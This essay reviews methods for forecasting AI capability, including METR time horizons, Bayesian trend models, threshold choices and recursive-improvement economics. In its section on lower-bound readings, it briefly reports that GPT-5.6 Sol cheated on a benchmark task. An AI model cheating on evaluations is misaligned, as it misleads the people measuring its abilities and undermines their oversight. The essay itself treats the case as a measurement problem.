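Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. He had planned to forecast capability from training computation, which would have linked growth in computing to growth in ability. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a computation estimate and a METR horizon. Developers had not disclosed enough to estimate computation for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a horizon. METR measured several downloadable systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on its older tasks in 2025, so part of this gap comes from Costa's choice of task version.

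He also compared METR's old and new versions on seven systems measured with both. If the new tasks had only multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope of the new log horizons against the old ones would be 1. He estimated a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. In METR's own table, the horizon grew 34-fold on the old tasks and 89-fold on the new ones between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster who joined old readings to new ones without adjusting for the slope could mistake a change of tasks for a change in the speed of progress. But seven systems are too few to estimate the adjustment well, and Costa's regression treats the old values as exact.

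Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's programme. Costa calls his collection an audit sample, not a census, and his interest in horizons probably raised METR's share. Still, anyone who fits a trend to these 52 results relies on one set of tasks and one set of human completion times.

### Putting the errors into a Bayesian model

The state-space model of computing growth had an equation for measurement error, in which each reading was the true level plus independent noise. Horizons need a fuller version:

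zᵢ = c + kyᵢ + uᵢ.

Here yᵢ is the true log horizon of system i and zᵢ is the measured one. The constant c is an error that affects all systems equally, k stretches or compresses the scale, and uᵢ is the error specific to system i.

**Errors in human times** carry over into the horizons fitted to them. A Bayesian model can account for these errors by treating each task's true length as unknown and giving it a prior. METR's estimates of the noise imply a standard deviation on the log scale of 1.05 for an expert's guess and 0.78/√n for the mean of n timings. Suppose the prior for a task's length has a median of one hour and a log standard deviation of 2, and the recorded value is 20 hours. If that value is a guess, the posterior median is about 10 hours. If it is the mean of four timings, the posterior median is about 18 hours. Tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore the most likely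 to have been overestimated. A rough correction for this noise lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, though METR considers the size of the effect very uncertain.

**Errors shared between systems** arise because every system attempts the same tasks. The published intervals correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.37 for uᵢ. If ten systems released at about the same time had independent errors of this size, the error in their average would have a standard deviation of 0.12. With a correlation of 0.5 between systems, it would be 0.27, and the ten readings would give less information than two independent ones. METR runs the bootstrap separately for each system, so its intervals do not show the correlations. A forecaster could estimate them from METR's public data by rerunning the bootstrap with the same redrawn tasks for every system.

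The error c cancels out when she estimates growth, because it raises early and late readings alike, but an error in k biases the estimate. If METR has overestimated how long the long tasks take and measured the short ones correctly, growth has been slower than the series shows. Costa's comparison suggests that k could plausibly be wrong by 20%, which would make the growth rate wrong by about 20%. Measuring more systems on the same tasks would not reduce this error, so she needs a prior on k until another group has timed its own long tasks.

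**Readings known only as lower bounds** should stay in the model as bounds. If METR's tasks show only that a horizon is above 16 hours, the likelihood is the probability of a reading above 16 hours:

P(z > ln 16 | y) = 1 − Φ((ln 16 − c − ky)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of uᵢ. Suppose the trend predicts a median horizon of 12 hours for a new system, with a log standard deviation of 0.6. Learning that the horizon is above 16 hours, and ignoring measurement error, raises the median to about 22 hours. Entering 16 as an exact value would understate progress. So would leaving the system out, since only the strongest systems go beyond the limit.

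GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score can be treated in a similar way. A system that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours is probably closer to a lower bound on its ability than to a best estimate. Failed human attempts also give lower bounds on task length. If a professional gives up after six hours, the task may well take longer. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to task length, and notes that including them as bounds would increase the measured task lengths. A Bayesian model could include them with a prior probability that a failure was unrelated to the task's length.

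## What do statistical fits to AI capability data imply?

A forecaster who fits a trend to METR's time horizons must first decide which systems to include, and this choice alone changes the growth rate more than twofold. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three starting dates, on both its old and current tasks. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the figures for the current tasks. The projected dates start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and count a month as 730 hours, including nights.

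| Systems released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, current tasks | Growth per year | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold | April 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | March 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | July 2027 |

METR gives a 95% interval for only one of the current estimates, 107 to 161 days for systems since 2023. The other two estimates fall outside that interval, which accounts for uncertainty about which tasks were sampled but not for the choice of starting date.

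Fitting a trend only to data from 2024 onwards works like a strong prior. Suppose the log growth rate was μ₁ before January 2024 and μ₂ afterwards. Dropping the older systems gives the same estimate of μ₂ as a changepoint model in which the forecaster is certain that the trend broke on that date and treats μ₁ as uninformative about μ₂. Starting in 2019 amounts to certainty that the trend never broke, and few people would defend either belief if they had to state it explicitly.

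A less extreme prior lets the new rate differ from the old one by a typical amount s:

μ₂ ~ Normal(μ₁, s²).

A doubling time of 197 days is a log growth rate of 1.29 a year, and 89 days is a rate of 2.86. In an invented example, the first is the old rate and the second is an estimate of the new rate, with a standard error of 0.35. The forecaster's prior for the new rate is normal, centered on the old rate, with standard deviation s. If s is 0.6, the posterior mean is 2.46, a doubling time of 103 days. If s is 0.2, the mean is 1.68, a doubling time of 151 days. The history of other technologies could help the forecaster choose s, but METR's series contains at most one such break, so it can't be used to estimate how large breaks usually are.

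### Four curves through the same data

METR estimates a horizon for each system and then fits a line through the horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, did both steps in one Bayesian model, so that uncertainty about the tasks carries over into the trend. The model has three parts:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)

bᵢ = α + κ ln tᵢ + εᵢ

θⱼ = f(dⱼ) + uⱼ.

The first line is the item response model that Liu and colleagues used, with ability θⱼ for system j and difficulty bᵢ for task i. In the second, difficulty rises with the human time tᵢ, and the term εᵢ allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. In the third, ability follows a trend f in the release date dⱼ, plus a deviation uⱼ for each system. Because difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time, the horizon grows exponentially if f is a straight line.

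Tasks of equal length varied widely in how hard they were for AI systems. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Moss then tried four shapes for f, using systems released up to December 2025. All four fitted about equally well, with the same Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) of 0.067. Their forecasts for the 50% horizon were very different:

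| Trend in ability | Parameters | One-month horizon, mean and 95% interval | 125-year horizon, mean and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

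Some forecasters of automated programming use a horizon of 125 years as a threshold, which is about ten and a half doublings beyond one month. Under the linear trend, horizons double every 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1), so growing from one month to 125 years takes almost four years. Under the quadratic trend, it takes 25 months, an average of 2.4 months per doubling. The dates from the two trends are ten months apart at the one-month threshold and 31 months apart at the 125-year threshold.

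A forecaster who weighted the three unbounded trends equally would get a mean crossing date around the start of 2031. If she gave the saturating trend the same weight as each of the others, she would have to assign about a 25% chance to the threshold never being crossed. A mean date cannot show that chance, which is one reason to report the probability of a crossing by each year instead.

Moss also tried a model with a finite-time singularity. The posterior for the singularity's date barely moved from the prior, so a date reported from such a fit mostly reflects the prior. Roodman's fit to economic history gave a more definite date because it used 12,000 years of growth data, while Moss's data covered only a few years of AI systems.

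The intervals in the table are too narrow, as Moss points out, because the model treats METR's human times as exact. AI coding assistants chose the priors and Moss judged them reasonable, but there was no test of how much the results depend on them. With thousands of task results, the choice of priors should matter little for the doubling time, but it could matter a good deal for the parameters that control the trend's curvature. Moss's dates seem to define a month as all 730 hours of a calendar month, since a working month of about 170 hours would put the trend below one hour at the end of 2025, well under METR's readings. Counting only working hours would make every crossing earlier by about two doublings.

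### What held-out scores measure

Moss compared the four trends by leave-one-out scores. The idea is to remove one result, fit the model to the rest, and note the probability it gives to the result that was removed. Repeating this for every result and adding up the logarithms gives the expected log predictive density:

score = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all results except yᵢ).

A model with unnecessary parameters tends to predict the missing results worse, so the score helps guard against overfitting. In practice, software approximates these refits by reweighting the draws from a single posterior.

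The four trends differed by at most about 6 points. The 228 tasks and at least 14 systems make more than 3,000 combinations, so the difference is about 0.002 per combination. This means that the probabilities the best and worst trends gave to a typical missing result differed by about 0.2%.

We should expect this near-tie whichever trend is right. If we remove GPT-5's result on one task, its results on some 200 others still determine the estimate of its ability almost completely, so the trend f hardly affects the prediction. METR (2026) uses a stricter test when comparing success curves, leaving out a whole family of similar tasks at a time, but the system's results on other families remain. Even removing a whole system from the middle of the series would only test how well the curve interpolates between neighbouring systems.

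Leave-one-out scores are much more useful for questions about the existing data. A data science student who extended Moss's model used them to choose a distribution for the times different people take on the same task. A Student t scored best at −1,097.5, followed by a lognormal at −1,164.9 and a Weibull at −1,219.3. The log times had heavy tails and were skewed to the right, whereas a Weibull is always skewed to the left on a log scale. Some people are very slow on a given task, and a heavy-tailed model gives those times less influence.

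The student treated the human times as uncertain and added a trend with one bend. The bend fell in early 2024, and the slope of ability rose from 0.41 to 3.14. Compared with a straight line, the bent trend received 64% of the stacking weight. Stacking mixes the predictions of several models and chooses weights wₖ that maximise

Σ ln(Σ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ | all results except yᵢ)).

The 64% is therefore not the probability that the trend broke. Suppose one model gives probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50 to two missing results, and the other gives 0.50 and 0.60. An equal mixture gives 0.55 to both and scores best, but using either model alone would lower the score by only 0.008. When predictions are this similar, small accidents in the data can change the weights a lot. The student also calls the result a lean rather than a clear win. Because stacking uses leave-one-out predictions, its weights are no better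 a guide to the future than the scores are.

### Leaving out the future

Leave-future-out testing is closer to real forecasting. It fits a model to earlier results, then scores the probabilities the model assigned to later ones. Farmer and Lafond's hindcast is similar but measures the size of the errors instead. A new system has no results in the fit, so the model has to predict its ability from the trend.

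Nobody has run the full test on Moss's four trends, but we can compare some published extrapolations with what happened next. METR's original paper reported that horizons doubled every seven months, with signs that they doubled about every four months in 2024. METR (2026), written by one of the original paper's main authors, reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original came out. The seven-month trend implies 2.4-fold growth over nine months, and the four-month trend implies 4.8-fold.

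Ho and colleagues extrapolated their index from September 2024 and found that the trend slightly underestimated the following year's systems. They chose the least favourable date they could, just before the spread of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every system that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

The largest forecasting error concerns a different measure, the time horizon of systems that must answer without writing out any reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) fitted a trend to data from 2019 to April 2026. The doubling time was about a year and changed little when any one AI system was left out, or when only questions with real human timings were used. Removing a single benchmark could shorten it by around 50 days. The median forecast was a horizon above 7 minutes by 2028 and about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.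 According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra nearly saturates the tests, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes is above the figure for 2028. The robustness checks only refitted the trend to parts of the same past data, so they could not have shown that later systems would depart from it.

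All three extrapolations were too low. The spread of reasoning models affected at least the first two, so the three errors are not independent, and trends that have recently been too low may not stay too low. Still, the errors show that a regime change can cause much larger misses than the published intervals suggest.

Leave-future-out testing also needs a longer series than is available so far. Moss's linear trend implies a horizon of about five hours for a system released in February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, or about 7 on private tasks alone. Both estimates are above the trend, but the uncertainty interval is wide, and a single system could be an unusually good release under any of the four trends. Even a clear result from a test over six or twelve months would leave the following six years uncertain.

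### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss's post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The claim depends on a distinction between two meanings of "80% success". What Moss calls the typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, while the marginal horizon uses a task picked at random from all tasks of that length.

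In an invented example, a third of the tasks of a given length are easy, a third average and a third hard, and each step up in difficulty lowers the log-odds of success by 2.5. If a system succeeds on 80% of its attempts at the average tasks, it succeeds on 98% at the easy ones and 25% at the hard ones. Its overall rate is only 68%, because its success rate can be at most 20 points higher on the easy tasks but is 55 points lower on the hard ones. It reaches 80% overall only on shorter tasks. If it instead succeeds on 50% of its attempts at the average tasks, its rates on the easy and hard ones are 92% and 8%. The overall rate is then also 50%, so the two definitions agree.

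For the most recent system in Moss's original analysis, the typical 80% horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal horizon was about 5 minutes. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss first interpreted METR's figure as a typical horizon, in which case it would greatly overstate the system's horizon for a task picked at random.

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's original paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including the hard ones, without calculating an average difficulty at each length. He expected a model that properly separated noise in the human times from real differences in difficulty to give an 80% horizon above METR's but below the typical horizon. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model and agreed that the marginal horizon is the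 right target. His 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice METR's.

Barry suspects the cause is that Moss used one parameter for all the variation in task difficulty that recorded length doesn't explain. Many of the recorded lengths are expert estimates, so this parameter would include estimation errors as well as real differences in difficulty, which would lower the marginal horizon. Barry treated estimated and timed lengths separately and defined the horizon using only timed tasks.

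Moss accepted that METR's figure is not a typical horizon but did not agree that it is a marginal one, and concluded that, for now, 80% horizons depend heavily on the prior. The replies seem right about the factor of ten. A later METR analysis estimated that correcting for noisy task lengths would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, with anything from no change to a 50% increase still possible. Moss's broader point still holds, since two careful Bayesian models of nearly the same data gave 80% horizons that differed by more than an order of magnitude.

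The disagreement matters less for dates than for present abilities:

| Trend | One month, typical | One month, marginal | 125 years, typical | 125 years, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 | Dec 2032 | Aug 2034 |
| Quadratic | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 | Feb 2030 | Dec 2030 |
| Power law | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 | Sep 2030 | Sep 2031 |

A 22-fold gap between two horizons is four and a half doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, this is a delay of 19 months, close to the 20 in the linear row. The delay is shorter on the other trends because their doubling times keep shrinking. For the 125-year threshold, replacing the linear trend with the quadratic moves the date by around three years, more than changing the definition does.

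### An S-curve with its midpoint in 2025

The saturating trend in Moss's comparison fitted as well as the others, so the data up to 2025 did not exclude a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth in the horizon may already have passed its inflection point. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 systems that METR had labelled state of the art on its old tasks, and estimated the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

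The date depends on how they measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas this curve minimises squared error in the horizon itself:

Σ(hⱼ − ĥⱼ)².

The best system in the sample, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 173 minutes, and overestimating it by 20% adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, so even predicting a horizon of zero adds only 29. The last few systems therefore determine the fit almost entirely. Their horizons were 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes between April and November 2025, a roughly steady increase in minutes, and an S-curve is closest to a straight line in its middle.

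Errors in the horizon estimates are much closer to equal as ratios than in minutes, which favours measuring squared error on the log scale. On METR's current tasks, the 95% interval is 5 minutes wide for that GPT-4 and six hours wide for GPT-5. A fit on the log scale gives full weight to the long exponential rise before 2025, and little sign of a bend remains. METR rejects logistic fits for this reason, and because a ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

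Later estimates exceed the curve's ceiling. The systems released on either side of the June 2025 inflection point had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling, which is twice the level at that point, must be around 200 minutes. METR had already estimated 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, though with an interval from 110 to 1,268. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours. The newer tasks give higher readings for recent systems, by up to 55% in METR's comparison, but correcting the 7-hour figure from private tasks for a 55% increase still leaves it above the ceiling.

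Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They fitted it to the task results with weak priors, using the same Bayesian software as Moss. The fit put the inflection point of base ability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. That exponential, continued from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a seven-month doubling time, gives a horizon of under four hours for February 2026, so the 12-hour reading was well above both forecasts. The plateau is harder to check because METR's standard tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

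To show that such products look exponential for a time, they prove a theorem about

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα),

where σ is the logistic function, x is time, and the k components reach their midpoints at intervals of α. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the growth rate of f:

[1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)].

Each bracket is close to 1 before a component's midpoint and close to 0 after it, so the growth rate starts near k, drops by about one as each component passes its midpoint, and ends near zero. Growth can only slow in this idealised form, so the theorem cannot explain the faster progress seen since 2024. The fitted model can account for that progress because its reasoning component applies only to systems trained to reason.

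Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, without offering a rigorous alternative, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They also acknowledge that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it, and that comparing errors between curves fitted in different ways is unfair. The failed ceiling does not refute their central argument that if growth has come from a few large innovations, future growth depends on whether another one arrives, which no curve fitted to the horizons can predict.

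### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Starting a trend in 2024 assumes that the pace of progress changed around then, and Epoch AI's index gives separate evidence on that change. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier of their capability scale, with the meeting point estimated from the data. The lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 after it, 1.95 times as fast.

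In initial tests on simulated data, the method usually detected a doubling of capability growth within two to three months at moderate noise. When growth stayed constant, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. This false-positive rate is high because the software searches for the most striking bend in the data, and noise usually creates one somewhere even when the underlying trend is straight.

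By Bayes' theorem, a positive result is then only weak evidence of an acceleration. If the method detects 90% of real accelerations (an assumed figure) and raises a false alarm in 38% of steady series, a detection multiplies the odds of an acceleration by 0.90/0.38, or about 2.4. A forecaster who started at 50% should move to 70%, and one who started at 20% should move to 37%. The real data fell just short of a detection, because the slope increased by a factor of 1.95 and the threshold was a doubling.

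Other series bend at about the same time, which strengthens the case for a break. METR's doubling time fell from seven months to four, a 1.75-fold acceleration, and the student's bent trend also changed slope in early 2024. These series cover many of the same AI systems, so an unusually good run of releases would affect them all. But errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans could not have caused the bend in Epoch AI's index, which doesn't use those estimates.

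The apparent acceleration in horizons may also come partly from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult. The frontier crossed most of that range between May 2024, when GPT-4o had a horizon of 5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes. The tasks can't explain all of the acceleration, because growth stayed fast beyond that range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 97 days, or every 122 days using the private-task figure for Opus 4.6.

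A real change in 2024 seems more likely than not. Reasoning models are the obvious cause, although the first one, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September, five months after the fitted break. If so, the forecast depends on whether they permanently raised the growth rate or produced a one-time gain spread over a few years. We can extend both slopes from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to October 2028, using Ho and colleagues' conversion from capability to hours. The pre-break slope gives a time horizon of about one week, counting 24 hours a day, and the post-break slope gives about 57 weeks.

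## How does a trend become a date for transformative AI?

A time horizon of 57 weeks in October 2028 would be a fact about test results. To get from there to a date for transformative AI, a forecaster has to choose a horizon that she thinks matters and argue that AI systems with that horizon would bring about the event. She also has to estimate how long people would take to put them to use, and decide whether the trend will last until then. If horizons grow exponentially, the date is

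t₀ + D × log₂(H/h₀) + delay.

Here h₀ is the horizon measured at date t₀, D is the doubling time and H is the threshold. METR's measurements supply t₀ and h₀ and constrain D, but they contain almost no information about H or the delay.

### How long a task is long enough?

The following dates start from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and use the 4.3-month doubling time from Moss's linear trend, with no delay.

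| Threshold | Doublings beyond 12 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.9 | early 2028 |
| 1 year | 9.5 | mid-2029 |
| 10 years | 12.8 | late 2030 |
| 125 years | 16.5 | start of 2032 |

The choice between one month and 125 years moves the date by almost four years, while varying the doubling time across its 95% credible interval moves the one-year date by only 13 months. The table counts nights and weekends, and excluding them would make every date about nine months earlier.

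A Bayesian would also put a prior on H. If the prior is lognormal, with 80% of its probability between one month and 125 years, uncertainty about H alone gives the date a standard deviation of about 18 months. More precise measurements of today's systems would not reduce this. She learns about H only when systems pass a candidate threshold and the event does not follow, which rules out the lower values and shifts the forecast later.

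The threshold also needs a success rate and a type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that, by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon will be years to decades for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but the 90% horizon on the same tasks will be closer to hours or days. A forecaster who sets her threshold at "one year" could therefore find that AI systems have already crossed it on one definition and are many doublings away on another.

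### From ability to use

A forecast about AI research can put the delay close to zero, because AI developers can use a new system in their own research before anyone else has access to it. A forecast about the wider economy has to allow for a longer delay. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, looked for signs that organisations were using coding agents to write software they would otherwise have bought. Purchased software had become a larger share of American investment, and installations of the commercial products they tracked had grown. But 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the product with agents.

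So some buyers had changed their decisions before any change was visible in the overall market, although the survey does not measure how much spending moved or whether the home-made tools work. The delay can be short where users can switch freely. By September 2026 programmers were posting 99.1% fewer questions a month on the advice site Stack Overflow than in 2022, but that decline began years before ChatGPT. An organisation that replaces its own software has to test, secure and maintain the replacement, and Malo and colleagues leave open whether better agents also make those steps cheaper.

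### Dates from computation

Before AI systems could do much worth measuring, forecasters relied on computing power. They estimated how much computation AGI would need, usually by comparison with the human brain, and when that much would become affordable. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much computation it would take to *train* something like a brain. It also allowed for better algorithms, which let developers reach the same result with less computation. Its median forecast for transformative AI was 2050.

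Davidson later added the effect of AI on AI research, and his model gave 2040 with the settings he chose at the time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data, mainly because computation and algorithms both improved faster than he had expected. The amount of computation required for transformative AI is still a guess based on biology, which is why forecasters turned to capability measurements once they existed.

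### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, starts its model from METR's trend and adjusts the trend's speed. The curve bends down if growth in computation and staff slows, and up as AI systems help with research. The model also allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. The group justifies this by arguing that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point go to infinity.

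The first milestone is the automated coder, a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reader of the forecasts objected that no company faces this choice, and that either option would ruin a company unless it was already far past the milestone. Another suggested comparing spending on AI with spending on salaries. The forecasters agreed that the definition has weaknesses but had found no better one.

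An automated coder is still some way from transformative AI. In the model's second stage, AI systems acquire research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until they make human AI researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, they improve themselves, which may or may not cause an intelligence explosion. With the median settings of December 2025, if better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of research speed in the third stage would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations.

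Between *AI 2027* and the December 2025 model, the median-parameter date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone, moved five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. The group traced the delay to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computation and staff | 1 year |
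| Experiments need computation as well as researchers | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted. Most of the rest came from correcting the equations. The old model contained an unintended assumption that research does not get harder as it advances, and a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research between the present and the superhuman coder.

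The forecast dates then moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update gives several reasons but not how much each contributed. METR had introduced its new tasks, results were available for three more systems, and both forecasters now thought horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo had also lowered his threshold from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

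Figures that Lifland posted below the update allow a rough estimate of how much the faster doubling and the lower threshold each contributed to Kokotajlo's year-and-a-half shift. If his doubling time is 4.5 months instead of 4, his date moves from June to October 2028. He had previously used 5.5 months, so the faster doubling should account for about a year of the shift. Raising the threshold from one year to 125 years then moves the date to December 2029. Those seven doublings take 14 months, but would take 31 if the doubling time stayed constant. Cutting the threshold from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, so it probably accounts for three to six months of the shift.

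Faster doubling moved the forecast a year earlier, but new data explains only part of that shift, since the forecasters also switched to METR's new tasks and reanalysed old measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 made the date earlier both by raising the measured trend and by leading Kokotajlo to lower the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes sense only if the system was more useful than its time horizon implied. If Kokotajlo was impressed by the system simply because its horizon was long, he counted the same evidence twice.

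### Three ways to set the threshold

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to see the horizon threshold as a serious weakness, and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Its preferred measure is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simplified version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time of the excess over one at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Here are the dates for that case and for some other inputs, counting from August 2026:

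| Inputs | Doublings | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Automated coder at 32-fold uplift | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | autumn 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | spring 2030 |

The threshold now matters much less, but the starting point matters more, and nobody has measured it well. The 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which METR thinks underestimates uplift because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. An earlier Anthropic survey gave 1.25, so the excess over 1 seems to have grown twelvefold in seven months. But the 1.25 is the median answer from 30 people chosen for their heavy use of the company's coding tool, while the 4 is the geometric mean of a different survey. Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them.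 A constant bias would affect the growth rate less than the level, but changing both the sample and the type of average could affect either.

The third method uses revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The forecaster guesses how much a company with an automated coder would earn and works out when capability would reach the corresponding level. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computation a company sets aside for customers.

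All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for each method, mostly from the last two years of data on the same few companies, and then ran them through the same model. The AI Futures Project says its members may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views. Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

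### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and one of them, which controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Thomas Kwa built a smaller model without time horizons, which he describes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Its two equations are

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

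f = σ(v(ln(CS) − ln E)).

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is computation, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. That share follows an S-curve as C × S grows, reaching one half when C × S equals E. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computation, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder.

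People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so at 99% automation each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour. Under Kwa's assumptions, α is between about 0.1 and 0.35. If α is 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research by a factor of only 2.5. Growing computation contributes more, which is why the model still predicts that research output will increase 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032.

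Kwa drew the parameters from triangular distributions based on educated guesses. The guesses reflect some facts about early 2026, such as a rough estimate of how fast software was improving, but he did not fit the model to a time series. His median of 2032 therefore comes from passing a prior through the model's equations, without a likelihood to update it. The AI Futures model differs only partly, since some of its parameters are based on data and others on intuition. Kwa doubts that anyone can test his model on the past, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. He expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it down, but those exceptions are the possibilities on which people disagree most.

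### If AI speeds up AI research

A trend with a fixed growth rate fails if better AI systems make the next ones arrive sooner. The growth rate then depends on the level already reached, as in Roodman's equation for the world economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating even if staff and computation do not grow.

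They measure everything in elasticities. An elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% rise in one quantity raises another by 0.5%. Suppose developers make their algorithms 1% more efficient. This affects the pace of further improvements in two ways:

1. It changes the pace directly by a%. Existing knowledge helps, but the easiest ideas are gone, and in traditional industries a is well below 1.
2. It makes AI systems b% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the pace by c%. This loop contributes b × c.

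The total effect is

ε = a + bc.

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to efficiency raised to the power ε − 1. This growth rate rises over time if ε is above 1 and falls if ε is below 1. With invented values of a = 0.3, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, ε is 0.7 and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 19%. If c is 1.6 instead, ε is 1.1 and each doubling raises the growth rate by 7%.

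Feedback too weak to meet this condition can still break a trend. If research inputs keep growing at a steady rate and ε stays constant below 1, the long-run growth rate of efficiency is proportional to 1/(1 − ε). Raising ε from 0.4 to 0.7 would double that growth rate. A forecaster who sees growth speed up therefore can't tell from the series alone whether ε has passed 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration needs each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The AI Futures Project puts the index's current pace at 15 points a year. At that pace, a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by about 3.6 each year, and a 15% gain multiplies it by about 8.

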